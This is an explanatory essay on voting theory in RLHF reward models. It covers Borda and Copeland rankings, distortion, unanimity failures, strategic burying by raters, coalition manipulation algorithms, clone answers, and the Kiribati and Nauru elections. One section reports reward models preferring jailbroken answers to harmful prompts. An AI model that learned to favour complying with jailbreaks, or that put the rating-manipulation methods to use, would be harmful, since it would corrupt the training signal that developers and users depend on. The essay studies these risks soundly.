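Developers who collect several choices per pair often keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects do this and treat the minority's choices as noise. Every share P(x, y) then becomes 1 or 0, so the sum in the second step of the proof counts the rivals that an answer beats by majority. The Copeland rule ranks answers by this number. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss on majority labels produces the Copeland ranking.

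In the running example, A beats all three rivals, B beats two and C beats one. The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because no other option can win every contest. But it ignores margins, so A's three-to-two victory over B counts as much as B's five-to-nothing victory over C, and another rater joining the majority for A would not change the result.

Labels this one-sided can also push rewards towards infinity. Because A wins every comparison, widening its lead in reward always lowers the training loss, so the lead keeps growing unless the developer penalises large rewards or stops training early. The size of the reward gaps then depends on the penalty or the stopping point, and doesn't measure how much better the raters found A.

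### What choices leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how ignoring strength of preference can do harm, using the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

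Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gives an average gain of 1.2 units. But users would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it, so a reward model trained only on their choices would give the grant information a reward 1.39 points lower than the alternative. A model trained by regression on honest scores would give the grant information the higher reward.

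With more than two answers, the Borda count reflects to a limited extent how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another, because it counts the answers ranked between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the share of answers that the rater likes less, then averages those shares across raters. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, most answers are near the middle, so a small rise in utility there moves an answer past many others, while even a large rise at the extremes moves it past few. An answer that would change someone's life can therefore score only slightly higher than one they quite like.

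Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a strength, because a rule that takes intensity into account rewards people who fake it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. The grant example violates the same-distribution condition because opinions on the grant vary much more than opinions on ordinary advice.

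No method that uses only the pairwise choices can fully solve this problem. The previous section considered a version of Rater 5 who halved every score. If those lower scores reflect weaker preferences, A has the highest average utility, but if the original scores are right, B does. The five rankings are identical in both cases, and so are the pairwise choices, so any such method must give the same answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. The Borda count can also go wrong when the majority is right. If the halved scores are accurate, A has the highest average utility and wins every majority comparison, yet the Bradley–Terry model still ranks B first.

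### How much welfare the Borda count can lose

The impossibility result assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. Real raters sometimes choose the other answer, and they do so more often when their preference is weak, so the frequency of their choices carries some information about the strength of their preferences. Gölz and colleagues measure how much this information helps. In their model, each rater has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each answer x, and chooses x over y with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))). The number s, which the paper calls β, sets how closely choices follow utilities. They define a rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the rule achieves.

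If each rater makes one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large. The Borda count does worse. Its distortion is always above this floor and reaches at least about s when s is large, but it never exceeds the square of the expression. At s = 5, a rater with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better answer 99% of the time. The floor for any rule is then about 2.5 and the ceiling for the Borda count about 6.4, so the Borda winner always delivers at least 16% of the best possible average utility.

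A variant of the grant example shows where the floor comes from. Suppose the 20% of students with low incomes get a utility of 1 from the grant information and 0 from the alternative, while the other 80% get 0 from the grant information and 0.1 from the alternative. With s = 5, the low-income students choose the grant information 99% of the time. The others barely care, so they choose the alternative only 62% of the time. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, the grant information would lose 80% to 20%, but because the majority choose inconsistently, the overall split is almost exactly even. Even so, one can't tell from the choices that the grant information has two and a half times the average utility of the alternative (0.20 versus 0.08).

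These bounds describe the worst possible populations, so they don't estimate the loss in a typical dataset. Collecting more anonymous choices still won't remove the problem, because the lower bound on the loss holds even with unlimited data.

### An early experiment with mixed instructions

Raters can also disagree because they followed different instructions. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of pairwise choices published by Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the data and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied.

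| Training data | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the harmless half resisted the jailbreaks but did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model recovered most of the helpfulness but preferred the jailbroken answer in a quarter of cases. The researchers attribute this to the Borda count, because complying with a harmful request often looks very helpful, which partly offsets the harm. The figures fit that explanation, but almost any way of blending the two halves would give results between the two extremes. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

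As a remedy, the researchers trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, and then ranked answers by the bottom of the range. With the combined data, the better of two versions now ranked the jailbroken answer higher in 13.4% of cases, while agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. Ranking by the bottom of the range is itself a new and cautious voting rule. It gives a small group with strong objections something close to a veto, which suits dangerous requests better than matters of taste.

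### When the reward model is too simple for its rule

A real reward model computes every score from features of the text using shared parameters, so changing one reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can give one answer a higher reward than another even when every rater prefers the other. The Borda count itself never does this, because an answer that everyone ranks higher always earns more points.

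A small example loosely based on their proof has five raters and two features, length and warmth. Three like long answers and give warmth twice as much weight as length. The other two like short answers and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The numbers measure each answer relative to Y, so Z is a slightly shorter and slightly warmer version of Y. All five raters prefer Z to Y, three for its warmth and two for its brevity. But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.2 and warmth about 0.1. Z loses 0.0002 for being shorter and gains 0.0001 for being warmer, so it scores below Y.

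The model has two weights to fit six comparisons. Five of the comparisons set a much longer answer against a shorter one and split the raters three to two, so they largely determine the weights. Reversing Y and Z adds almost nothing to the loss because the two answers are similar. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences then have the most influence on how the model divides that budget.

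Unanimity can in principle fail for more flexible models too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, or neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They also point out that full agreement is rare among many raters but quite likely when the voters are a few written principles, as in methods that judge answers by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer could be better on all three and still get a lower reward. However, their proofs tailor the answers to the size of the model, and the two answers ranked in the wrong order are nearly identical, as Y and Z are, so the reversal would do little harm by itself.

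Evidence from real ballots suggests that reversals are uncommon but not negligible. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate on. Each sample had 500 cases, each with five people's rankings of four statements, and the model used 768 features per statement. The model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Only the first figure is clear evidence that the model is too simple, because a perfect Borda count would also overrule some majorities.

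There are ways to restore unanimity, at a price:

- Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most majority wins that a linear model can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This works if a linear model could reproduce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues, who also found a correctable slip in the earlier impossibility proof, note that nobody can check this condition without full rankings.
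- Nasipuri and colleagues' own method penalises the model directly for each comparison it gets wrong. It cut the reversals to 0.44% and 1.72%, but they appear to have counted them on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the gain on new answers may be smaller.
- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that linear models respect unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared answers point evenly in all directions and have equal length. Real answers are unlikely to be so tidy, and majorities can still lose.

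Using majority labels doesn't guarantee that a reward model will respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair must sometimes violate them.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into a part due to answers the model can't tell apart and a part due to preferences that no single score can express. A bigger model removes some of the first but exposes more of the second. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The full cycle appears only if the model distinguishes all three answers, rather than treating x and z as the same, and no set of rewards can fit that cycle. The bigger model can still produce any scores the smaller one could, so its best possible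 fit is never worse. But more of its remaining error comes from the raters' disagreement, which extra capacity can't fix.

### Which answers the raters compare

The proof of the Borda result also requires every answer to face the same mix of opponents. The result still holds if a developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same source, but the Borda count then weights each opponent by how often it appears. In the running example, B beats C and D 20 percentage points more often than A does. Against A and B, A does 10 points better than B, counting a comparison between identical answers as a tie. B therefore gets the higher reward only if C and D make up more than a third of the answers drawn. With the same raters, a developer whose model rarely writes answers like C and D would get a reward model that prefers A. Adding near-copies of an answer also shifts the mix.

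If some pairs of answers are compared more often than they would be under independent draws, an answer compared mostly with weak ones can win often without deserving a high reward. The order of the rewards then need not match any Borda count.

The choice of pairs matters even more when training limits how far the language model may move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with s. In their example, most raters love answer c, slightly like a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, and both a and b usually lose to it, but b loses slightly less often because of the minority's votes. The reward model therefore ranks b above a. Since the starting model almost never writes c, training within the limit can only shift probability between a and b, and it shifts probability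 toward b, although a is far better for the average rater. If the developer can pair answers in any pattern, the distortion has no upper limit.

The problem comes from reducing the choices to one score per answer. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of answers that no permitted alternative would beat in pairwise choices. Gölz and colleagues show that this method keeps distortion at about s/2, the lowest possible level, in all these settings.

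### When one rater judges each pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well despite these flaws in its implicit rule because developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. Every recorded share is then 1 or 0, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same ranking. If one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest reward.

The theorem holds, but its Condorcet winner is the winner among the recorded labels, where each "majority" is one person. In the running example, suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair. A wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 38.4%, and B wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 1 × 1, or 40%. B is therefore the recorded Condorcet winner slightly more often than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner for the whole group. If one rater consistently judges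 every pair for a prompt, the recorded winner is that rater's favourite.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately and lets the model fit its labels exactly. A reward model that generalises across thousands of similar prompts can't memorise every label. Where different raters have judged similar pairs, it will tend to learn the share who chose each kind of answer, and fitting those shares produces the Borda count again. Neither theorem settles how far real reward models do this, so it has to be tested empirically.

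The assumption fails for datasets with several raters per pair, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, if the developer trains on every individual choice. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and majority preferences "largely incidental" because it results from the cost of labels. For such datasets, they recommend taking the majority label for each pair before training, so that the developer chooses the Copeland rule deliberately.

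## How misranking changes a Borda count

With sincere ballots, B has 12 points in the running example, A has 11, C has 6 and D has 1. Rater 1, whose true ranking is A, B, C, D, can make A win by burying B, which means ranking it below its true place. If Rater 1 reports A, C, D, B, A still gets three points from the ballot, but B gets zero instead of two, and A wins by 11 to 10.

B's supporters can do the same. Rater 4, whose true ranking is B, A, C, D, can answer with B, C, D, A. This takes two points from A and puts B back in the lead by 10 to 9. The table shows what happens if the other two supporters of A then also bury B.

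| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 | B |
| Rater 1 buries B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 | A |
| Rater 4 also buries A | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | B |
| Rater 2 also buries B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 | A and C tie |
| Rater 3 also buries B | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | C |

C wins in the end, although all five raters prefer B to C and four of them also prefer A to C.

Compromising, the counterpart of burying, means ranking a tolerable option higher than one truly places it. Suppose Rater 5's true ranking were C, B, D, A. If everyone ranked sincerely, A and B would tie at 11 points and C would have only 7. Rater 5 can't make C win, but by reporting B, C, D, A they can break the tie in favour of B and avoid A, their last choice. In the running example, Rater 5 casts this same ballot sincerely, so a developer can't tell from a ballot alone whether the rater was compromising.

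### Why the points go to C

Each ballot gives out a fixed total of points, so a rater can't take points from B without giving them to another option. When Rater 1 moves B from second place to last, C and D each move up a place and gain a point, though Rater 1 likes neither of them. By the last row of the table, the misreports have lowered B's score by six points and A's by two, and raised C's and D's by four each.

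Because a Borda count gives each rank a fixed number of points, a single misreport can also have a large effect. Rater 1 truly ranks A one place above B, which gives A a one-point lead. Burying B in last place, with A first, raises that lead to three points with four options, or m − 1 points with m options. With ten answers, one rater who does this adds as much to A's lead over B as nine raters who sincerely rank A just above B.

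According to an article published by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Borda argued in 1784 for making the steps equal. His reason was that nothing in a ranking of three candidates suggests a bigger gap between the first and second than between the second and third. Equal gaps are a reasonable guess about a sincere voter, but a rater who buries B takes advantage of that guess by moving C and D between A and B.

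Raters can also bury B when they make pairwise choices instead of filling in a ranking form. A rater does this by falsely choosing C over B and D over B, which are two of the six choices. If Rater 1 did this and the developer trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on everyone's choices, the model would give A the highest reward, because its rewards follow the same order as the Borda count.

### The best ballot for one rater

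A rater who knows the other ballots can find a winning misreport without trying every ranking. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, gave a greedy method, meaning one that fills the ballot place by place and never goes back. For the Borda count it comes down to three steps:

1. Add up the points from everyone else's ballots.
2. Put the favourite first.
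3. Rank the remaining options in rising order of their current points, so that the strongest rival comes last.

The other four raters give A 8 points, B 10, C 5 and D 1. Rater 1 should therefore report A, D, C, B, and A wins with 11 points to B's 10. The earlier ballot, A, C, D, B, also made A win, but it gave C an extra point without helping A.

If the greedy ballot, which puts A first and ranks the rivals from weakest to strongest, doesn't make A win, no other ballot will. Putting A first can only help A. If a winning ballot ranks a stronger rival above a weaker one, A still wins after the two are swapped. The stronger rival loses points, and the weaker one can't end up with more than the stronger one had before, because it started with no more points and now gets what the ballot used to give the stronger one. Repeated swaps therefore turn any winning ballot into the greedy one, with A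 still winning.

If a rater's favourite can't win, they can repeat the method with their second choice in first place, then their third, and so on until they find one that can. In the example of compromising, Rater 5 would find that C can reach only 7 points and that B can reach 12. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but with this search the rater has to try at most nine ballots.

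### Why coalitions can solve a hard problem

A coalition has to coordinate its ballots. In the last row of the table, A's three supporters all gave their second-place points to C, and C won. They could have elected A against the same two opposing ballots. Those ballots give B 6 points, C 4, D 2 and A none. If each supporter in turn applies the greedy method to the totals so far, all three submit the ranking A, D, C, B, and A wins with 9 points to D's 8, C's 7 and B's 6.

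Even this plan can fail, because Rater 5, who ranks A last, could respond by moving D from third place to first. D would then win with 10 points, although it had only one point in the sincere count and every rater prefers both B and C to D.

Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, proved that if a coalition of a given size can elect its favourite, this turn-by-turn method succeeds with at most one extra member. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules*, give an example in which it needs the extra member. The honest ballots give X 3 points, Y 4, Z 5 and the coalition's favourite, P, none. The method's first ballot ranks them P, X, Y, Z, which brings all three rivals to 5 and P to 3. The second must give one rival two more points,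 so that rival reaches 7 and P only 6. Two members who plan together can instead report P, Y, X, Z and P, X, Z, Y. All four options then have 6 points, and P wins if ties are broken in its favour.

Finding such exact fits makes the problem hard. Each rival can receive only so many points before it overtakes P, and the members must assign all their points without pushing any rival past that limit. Davies and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even for a coalition of two. A fast method that solved every case would also yield fast methods for a large class of difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

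Their proof starts from a number puzzle already known to be hard. Given a list of targets, the puzzle is to find two orderings of the numbers 1 to q that add up, position by position, to the targets. For the targets 2, 5 and 5, the orderings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 work. The proof turns each ordering into a coalition member's ballot and each target into the number of points one rival can still receive without beating the coalition's candidate, so any method that always finds the ballots would also solve the puzzle. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, independently proved the same result and showed that it holds with only three honest ballots.

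Davies and colleagues then found that simple methods nearly always succeed. Their best method, Average Fit, pools the coalition's points. At each step it picks the rival that can take the most points per unfilled place without beating the coalition's favorite, and gives it the largest remaining number of points that fits. The coalition can always rearrange the result into valid ballots. The researchers tested Average Fit on random elections with 4 to 128 options, using a slower exact solver to find the smallest coalition that could succeed.

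| Method | Every ranking equally likely | Voters tend to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn greedy | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The figures show how often each method succeeded with the smallest possible coalition. In an earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010) found and verified the best manipulation in 99% of more than 60,000 random elections.

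NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so these results are consistent with the proof. Betzler and colleagues examined the cases their proof relies on and found that these leave many rivals with no spare room, which seems unlikely in a realistic election. They also point out that the computing time has to grow steeply only with the number of options. With four answers, for example, two raters who want A to win have only 36 pairs of ballots to try.

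Computational hardness may therefore stop a coalition that has no members to spare, faces a long list of options and needs an exact fit, but it doesn't stop a lone rater, a coalition with one member more than it needs, or anyone manipulating a short list. Having many honest raters gives better protection. In the 2014 tests, the smallest successful coalition had on average 6 to 9 members when every ranking was equally likely, and 33 to 42 when voters tended to agree, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that two or three people can usually change a result.

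### What a rater has to know

The greedy method uses everyone else's totals, which raters in a private labelling task don't normally see. Rater 1 could manage with less, but would still need to know four things:

- B is A's main rival. Burying C or D would achieve nothing.
- B's lead is small. Rater 1 can take only two points from B, so a lead of two would become a tie and a lead of three would survive.
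- C and D are far enough behind to receive extra points safely.
- Few other raters are burying too. In the fourth row of the table, Rater 2 buries B and lifts C into a tie with A.

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, note that sincerity is the best policy for a rater who knows nothing about the others and so considers all their possible ballots equally likely. Every pair of options is then equally likely to be in a close race, so ranking a worse option above a better one only makes the worse one more likely to win. Partial information can be enough for a rater to gain by misranking, as the neural networks trained on poll-like data showed.

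### What people did in the laboratory

Kube and Puppe tested how people use knowledge of other voters' preferences. They put 144 people, almost all students, into committees of three at the University of Bonn in 2006. Each committee chose among four options by a Borda count that gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and each option paid each member a different sum. One member knew everyone's preferences, while the other two knew only their own.

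If everyone ranked the options sincerely, the informed member's second choice beat their first choice by 10 points to 9. The informed member could bury the second choice by ranking it last and moving the hopeless fourth option to second. The first choice would then win with 9 points to 8 each for the second and third choices, and the informed member would earn an extra €1.50.

| What the informed member knew | Manipulated to get their first choice |
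|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11% and 17% |
| The others' preferences and actual ballots | 50% and 52% |

Each row has two figures because the researchers ran the experiment with two sets of payoffs. In one set the first choice paid all three members equally, and in the other the second choice did. The choice of payoffs made no significant difference, so a dislike of unequal pay doesn't explain why so few people buried.

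Uncertainty is a better explanation, because burying leaves the informed member's first choice only one point ahead. If another member unexpectedly swaps two options, the informed member can end up with their third choice and lose more than they stood to gain. In 47% of the decisions made without seeing the ballots, the informed member instead ranked their second choice first, which widened its lead from one point to three. This is a form of compromising, although their second choice would have won anyway if the others had voted sincerely.

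The caution was reasonable, because about a quarter of the uninformed members' votes were insincere. To check whether these members were trying to block a better-informed opponent, Kube and Puppe ran new sessions with 96 people in which nobody had extra information. People in the same two roles voted insincerely about as often. Several said in questionnaires that they had wanted to do more than report their preferences.

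The researchers regard the 50% rate as an upper bound on manipulation in real life, where voting is more complicated. That bound seems too low for AI training. Participants played the informed role only once, learned the results only at the end and had little money at stake. A rater who judges thousands of answers has more practice, and one who cares about a model's politics may have a stronger motive. Anyone can also run the greedy method on a computer.

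A second experiment, in Bassi's *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (2015), suggests that people often misreport badly. It compared the Borda count with plurality and approval voting, and the Borda count produced the fewest sincere votes and the fewest votes that were the best response to the situation. Poorly chosen misreports can still do damage, as C's victory in the running example shows. Davies and colleagues (2010) cite signs of strategic voting in 1991, when Kiribati used a variant of the Borda count to select its presidential candidates. In simulations in Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), the Borda count was among the four most vulnerable of eight rules.

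### Borda's "honest men"

When someone objected that voters could put their favourite's strongest competitor last, Borda reportedly replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." The MAA article traces the remark to page 130 of a 1919 biography by Jean Mascart. The biography was published 120 years after Borda's death, so he may never have used those exact words.

According to the MAA article, the French Academy of Sciences adopted the Borda count for membership elections in 1795 on the advice of the statesman Pierre Daunou, and later used it to elect Napoleon. In 1800, Napoleon asked for a review of the voting system. Daunou wrote the report and turned against the rule he had recommended. His main complaint was that the result between two candidates depends on where voters rank the others, which is also why burying works.

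The MAA article says the Academy's successor kept the Borda count for some types of election. But the biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda* cites Mascart's book for the claim that the Academy apparently dropped the rule under Napoleon's influence.

Borda's reply depends on honesty that most developers can't check. Honest raters must be willing to report their true ranking even when they know that a different ballot would make their favourite win. Raters with no stake in the result may well do this, but it is riskier to assume it of people with a commercial or political interest in which answer wins.

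### When burying can't work

For some sets of preferences, raters can't manipulate the Borda count. Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi, in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, show that a simple condition on each pair of options is enough. Either all the permitted rankings put the same option higher, or the number of places between the two options depends only on which is higher. In the second case, a rater who prefers A to B can't increase A's lead over B by misreporting, because every permitted ballot with A above B gives A the same lead.

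This condition is very restrictive. Suppose each option must come first in at least one permitted ranking, and the rule must be safe however the developer breaks ties. The only sets that qualify then consist of one ranking and its rotations, which move the last option to the top one step at a time. For four options, such a set could be:

- A, B, C, D
- D, A, B, C
- C, D, A, B
- B, C, D, A

Raters who prefer A to B place A exactly one step higher, while those who prefer B to A place B exactly three steps higher. Rater 1's misreport (A, C, D, B) isn't on the list, but neither is Rater 4's sincere ranking (B, A, C, D). With ten options, such a set could include only 10 of more than 3.6 million rankings. The Borda count is safest with these rankings, which are also the ones that give majority voting the most trouble because they create majority cycles.

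There are a few exceptions. If ties always go to the alphabetically first option, the rule is also safe when the only permitted rankings are ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA. Any set of two rankings is safe too, but if there are more than two options, at least one option can't be anyone's first choice.

The Borda count can be manipulated even when preferences lie along a line, a condition that makes choosing the median rater's favourite strategyproof. Suppose A to D run from the shortest answer to the longest, and Rater 5's true ranking is B, C, A, D. Sincere ballots then give a 12–12 tie between A and B. Rater 4 can make B win by 12 to 10 by reporting B, C, D, A, a believable ranking for someone whose ideal length is close to B's. A developer could reject every ballot outside a safe set, but a rater whose true ranking was outside it could not report it.

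## How added and duplicated options change a Borda count

Adding an option can change the result of a Borda count even when every rater is honest, because an option's points depend on what else is on the ballot. Whoever controls the list of options therefore has some control over the winner. Suppose someone who wants A to win adds A2, a copy of A with slightly clumsier wording, and all five raters sincerely rank it just below A. The places on each ballot are now worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

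| Options on the ballot | A | A2 | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 11 | – | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| With A2 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 2 |

A overtakes B, although nobody has changed their mind about the original answers. A beats A2 on all five ballots and so gains five points. B gains only two, from Raters 4 and 5, because the other three prefer both versions of A to B. In general, adding an option z changes x's lead over y by

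N(x, z) − N(y, z),

where N(x, z) is again the number of raters who prefer x to z. The new option doesn't have to be a copy or have any chance of winning. Any answer that the first three raters placed between A and B would help A just as much, as long as the other two raters didn't also place it between them.

B's supporters could respond by adding a copy of B that every rater places just below B, which ties A and B at 19 points each. If they then add a copy of C, B wins by 24 to 23, because all five raters prefer B to C and only four prefer A to C.

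A copy has less effect if raters can't tell it from the original. If all five raters treat A and A2 as tied, each gets 13.5 points and B still wins with 14. With a second copy, A and B tie at 16, and with a third, A wins 18.5 to 18. Each copy gives A half a point per rater and gives B one point for every rater who prefers B to A. Such copies therefore help an answer against rivals that most raters rank below it and hurt it against rivals that most raters rank above it.

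Voting theorists' standard test for this problem is independence of clones, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) traces to a 1987 paper by Tideman. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of its group wins, or which other option wins if none of them does. The Borda count fails this test, as the example with A2 shows. Plurality fails it too, but there an added clone usually hurts the group instead of helping it, because the clones split their supporters' first-place votes.

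### Why separate scores resist copying

Range voting adds up each answer's own scores, so adding A2 would leave A at 38 and B at 41 if raters score each answer separately. If they see all five answers side by side, they may lower A2's score to mark it as the worse version, or lower B's to leave room on the scale for A2.

Near-copies still have little effect on the result when each rater's scores are stretched to fill the scale, because a copy hardly changes a rater's highest or lowest score. But adding an answer much worse than all the others can change the result, as dropping D did earlier. Dividing by the standard deviation is also sensitive to copies, because they change the spread of each rater's scores.

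Adding copies of an answer can also help it win when scores are noisy. In the running example, B's mean is 8.2 and A's is 7.6. Suppose the list contains ten equally good versions of A, and the mean for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the ten means will be about 8.4 on average, so a version of A will often win by luck. Having new raters score the leading answers again removes this advantage.

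### Dummy candidates in Kiribati

The best-documented case of padding the candidate list in a Borda count comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island republic where voters choose the president from three or four members of parliament nominated by their colleagues. Under the 1979 *Election of Beretitenti Act* (the Beretitenti is the president), if more than four members stood, each member of parliament ranked four of them in a secret ballot. Those four earned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank, and the four with the most points overall went forward to the national election.

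*Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes the 1991 contest, drawing on a 1993 study by Howard Van Trease. Four groups put up two candidates each.

| Candidate | Group | First places | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 63 |
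| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 22 |

The government and Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, had agreed to exchange lower preferences. Their second candidates, Boanareke and Tinga, received no first places but collected 25 of the 41 second places and 26 of the 41 third places, which was enough to keep out Tito, the popular opposition leader. Boanareke and Tinga then went home to their islands and didn't campaign. Together they won less than 10% of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

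This result depended on the extra candidates. The law automatically nominated everyone who stood if there were only three or four candidates, so Tito would have been on the national ballot if each group had put up only its leader. The plan also depended on members leaving Tito off their ballots or ranking him low, so the Kiribati case combines adding candidates with burying a rival.

It is hard to say how much of this was misreporting. Reilly calls the contest a clear case of strategic manipulation, and the totals are consistent with a deal between the two groups. But the ballots were secret, and some government members may sincerely have preferred a minor colleague to the leader of the opposition. The case is good evidence that organised groups in a small electorate can use dummy candidates to change a result. A single contest with 41 voters can't show how often this happens, and Reilly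 describes his findings as "necessarily impressionistic".

Tito later became president, and in October 2002 he signed Kiribati's *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002*, which replaced the points count with two rounds of voting. In each round, each member has one vote and the top two candidates go forward. The act's explanatory memorandum gives simplicity as the reason and doesn't mention 1991.

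The new rule is only slightly harder to exploit. Suppose a disciplined bloc in the 41-member parliament wants to keep Tito out, and all the other members put him first. The bloc would have needed 26 votes under the Borda count. Under the new rule it needs 28, split evenly between two of its candidates in each round. Teannaki and Teiwaki together received 28 first places in 1991. The Borda count made exclusion easier that year, but a large enough majority can exclude candidates without it. According to the Wikipedia article *2024 Kiribati presidential election*, the ruling party won a supermajority in parliament in 2024 and was able to block opposition candidates.

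### Nauru's smaller steps

Nauru, another Pacific island state, has elected its parliament since 1971 by a rule that gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Voters must rank every candidate. The rule is called the Dowdall rule after Desmond Dowdall, the Secretary for Justice who apparently persuaded the cabinet to adopt it. Nauru used it again in October 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *2025 Nauruan parliamentary election*.

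The Dowdall rule gives more weight to first places than the Borda count does, so A wins the running example even without a copy. The table shows the effect of adding one copy of A under each rule, with tied answers again sharing their points.

| Options on the ballot | Borda, A | Borda, B | Dowdall, A | Dowdall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 11 | 12 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Copy just below A | 16 | 14 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
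| Copy tied with A | 13.5 | 14 | 2.89 | 3.00 |

Under the Dowdall rule, copying an option can help or hurt it, depending on how closely the copy matches. A clumsy copy still helps A, because it pushes B from second place to third on three ballots. A copy that raters can't tell from the original makes A lose, because A shares its first places with the copy.

The Dowdall rule limits what dummy candidates can do on a single ballot. Under the Borda count, each dummy adds a point to the lead that a rater can give a favourite by ranking a rival last. Under the Dowdall rule, moving a rival from second to last among m candidates raises the favourite's lead over it only from 1/2 to 1 − 1/m, which is less than double however many dummies stand.

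Nauru's elections don't show whether this limit matters in practice. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting there and hardly any evidence against it. He thought large-scale manipulation was unlikely because voters would need so much information and coordination. Nauru also has no political parties, which would be the obvious organisers of dummy candidates elsewhere.

### Paraphrases in a reward model's training data

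In AI training, near-copies appear even when no one is trying to rig the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, so a sample can easily contain many paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. The Borda scores therefore depend partly on how the developer samples and filters answers, as well as on what raters want.

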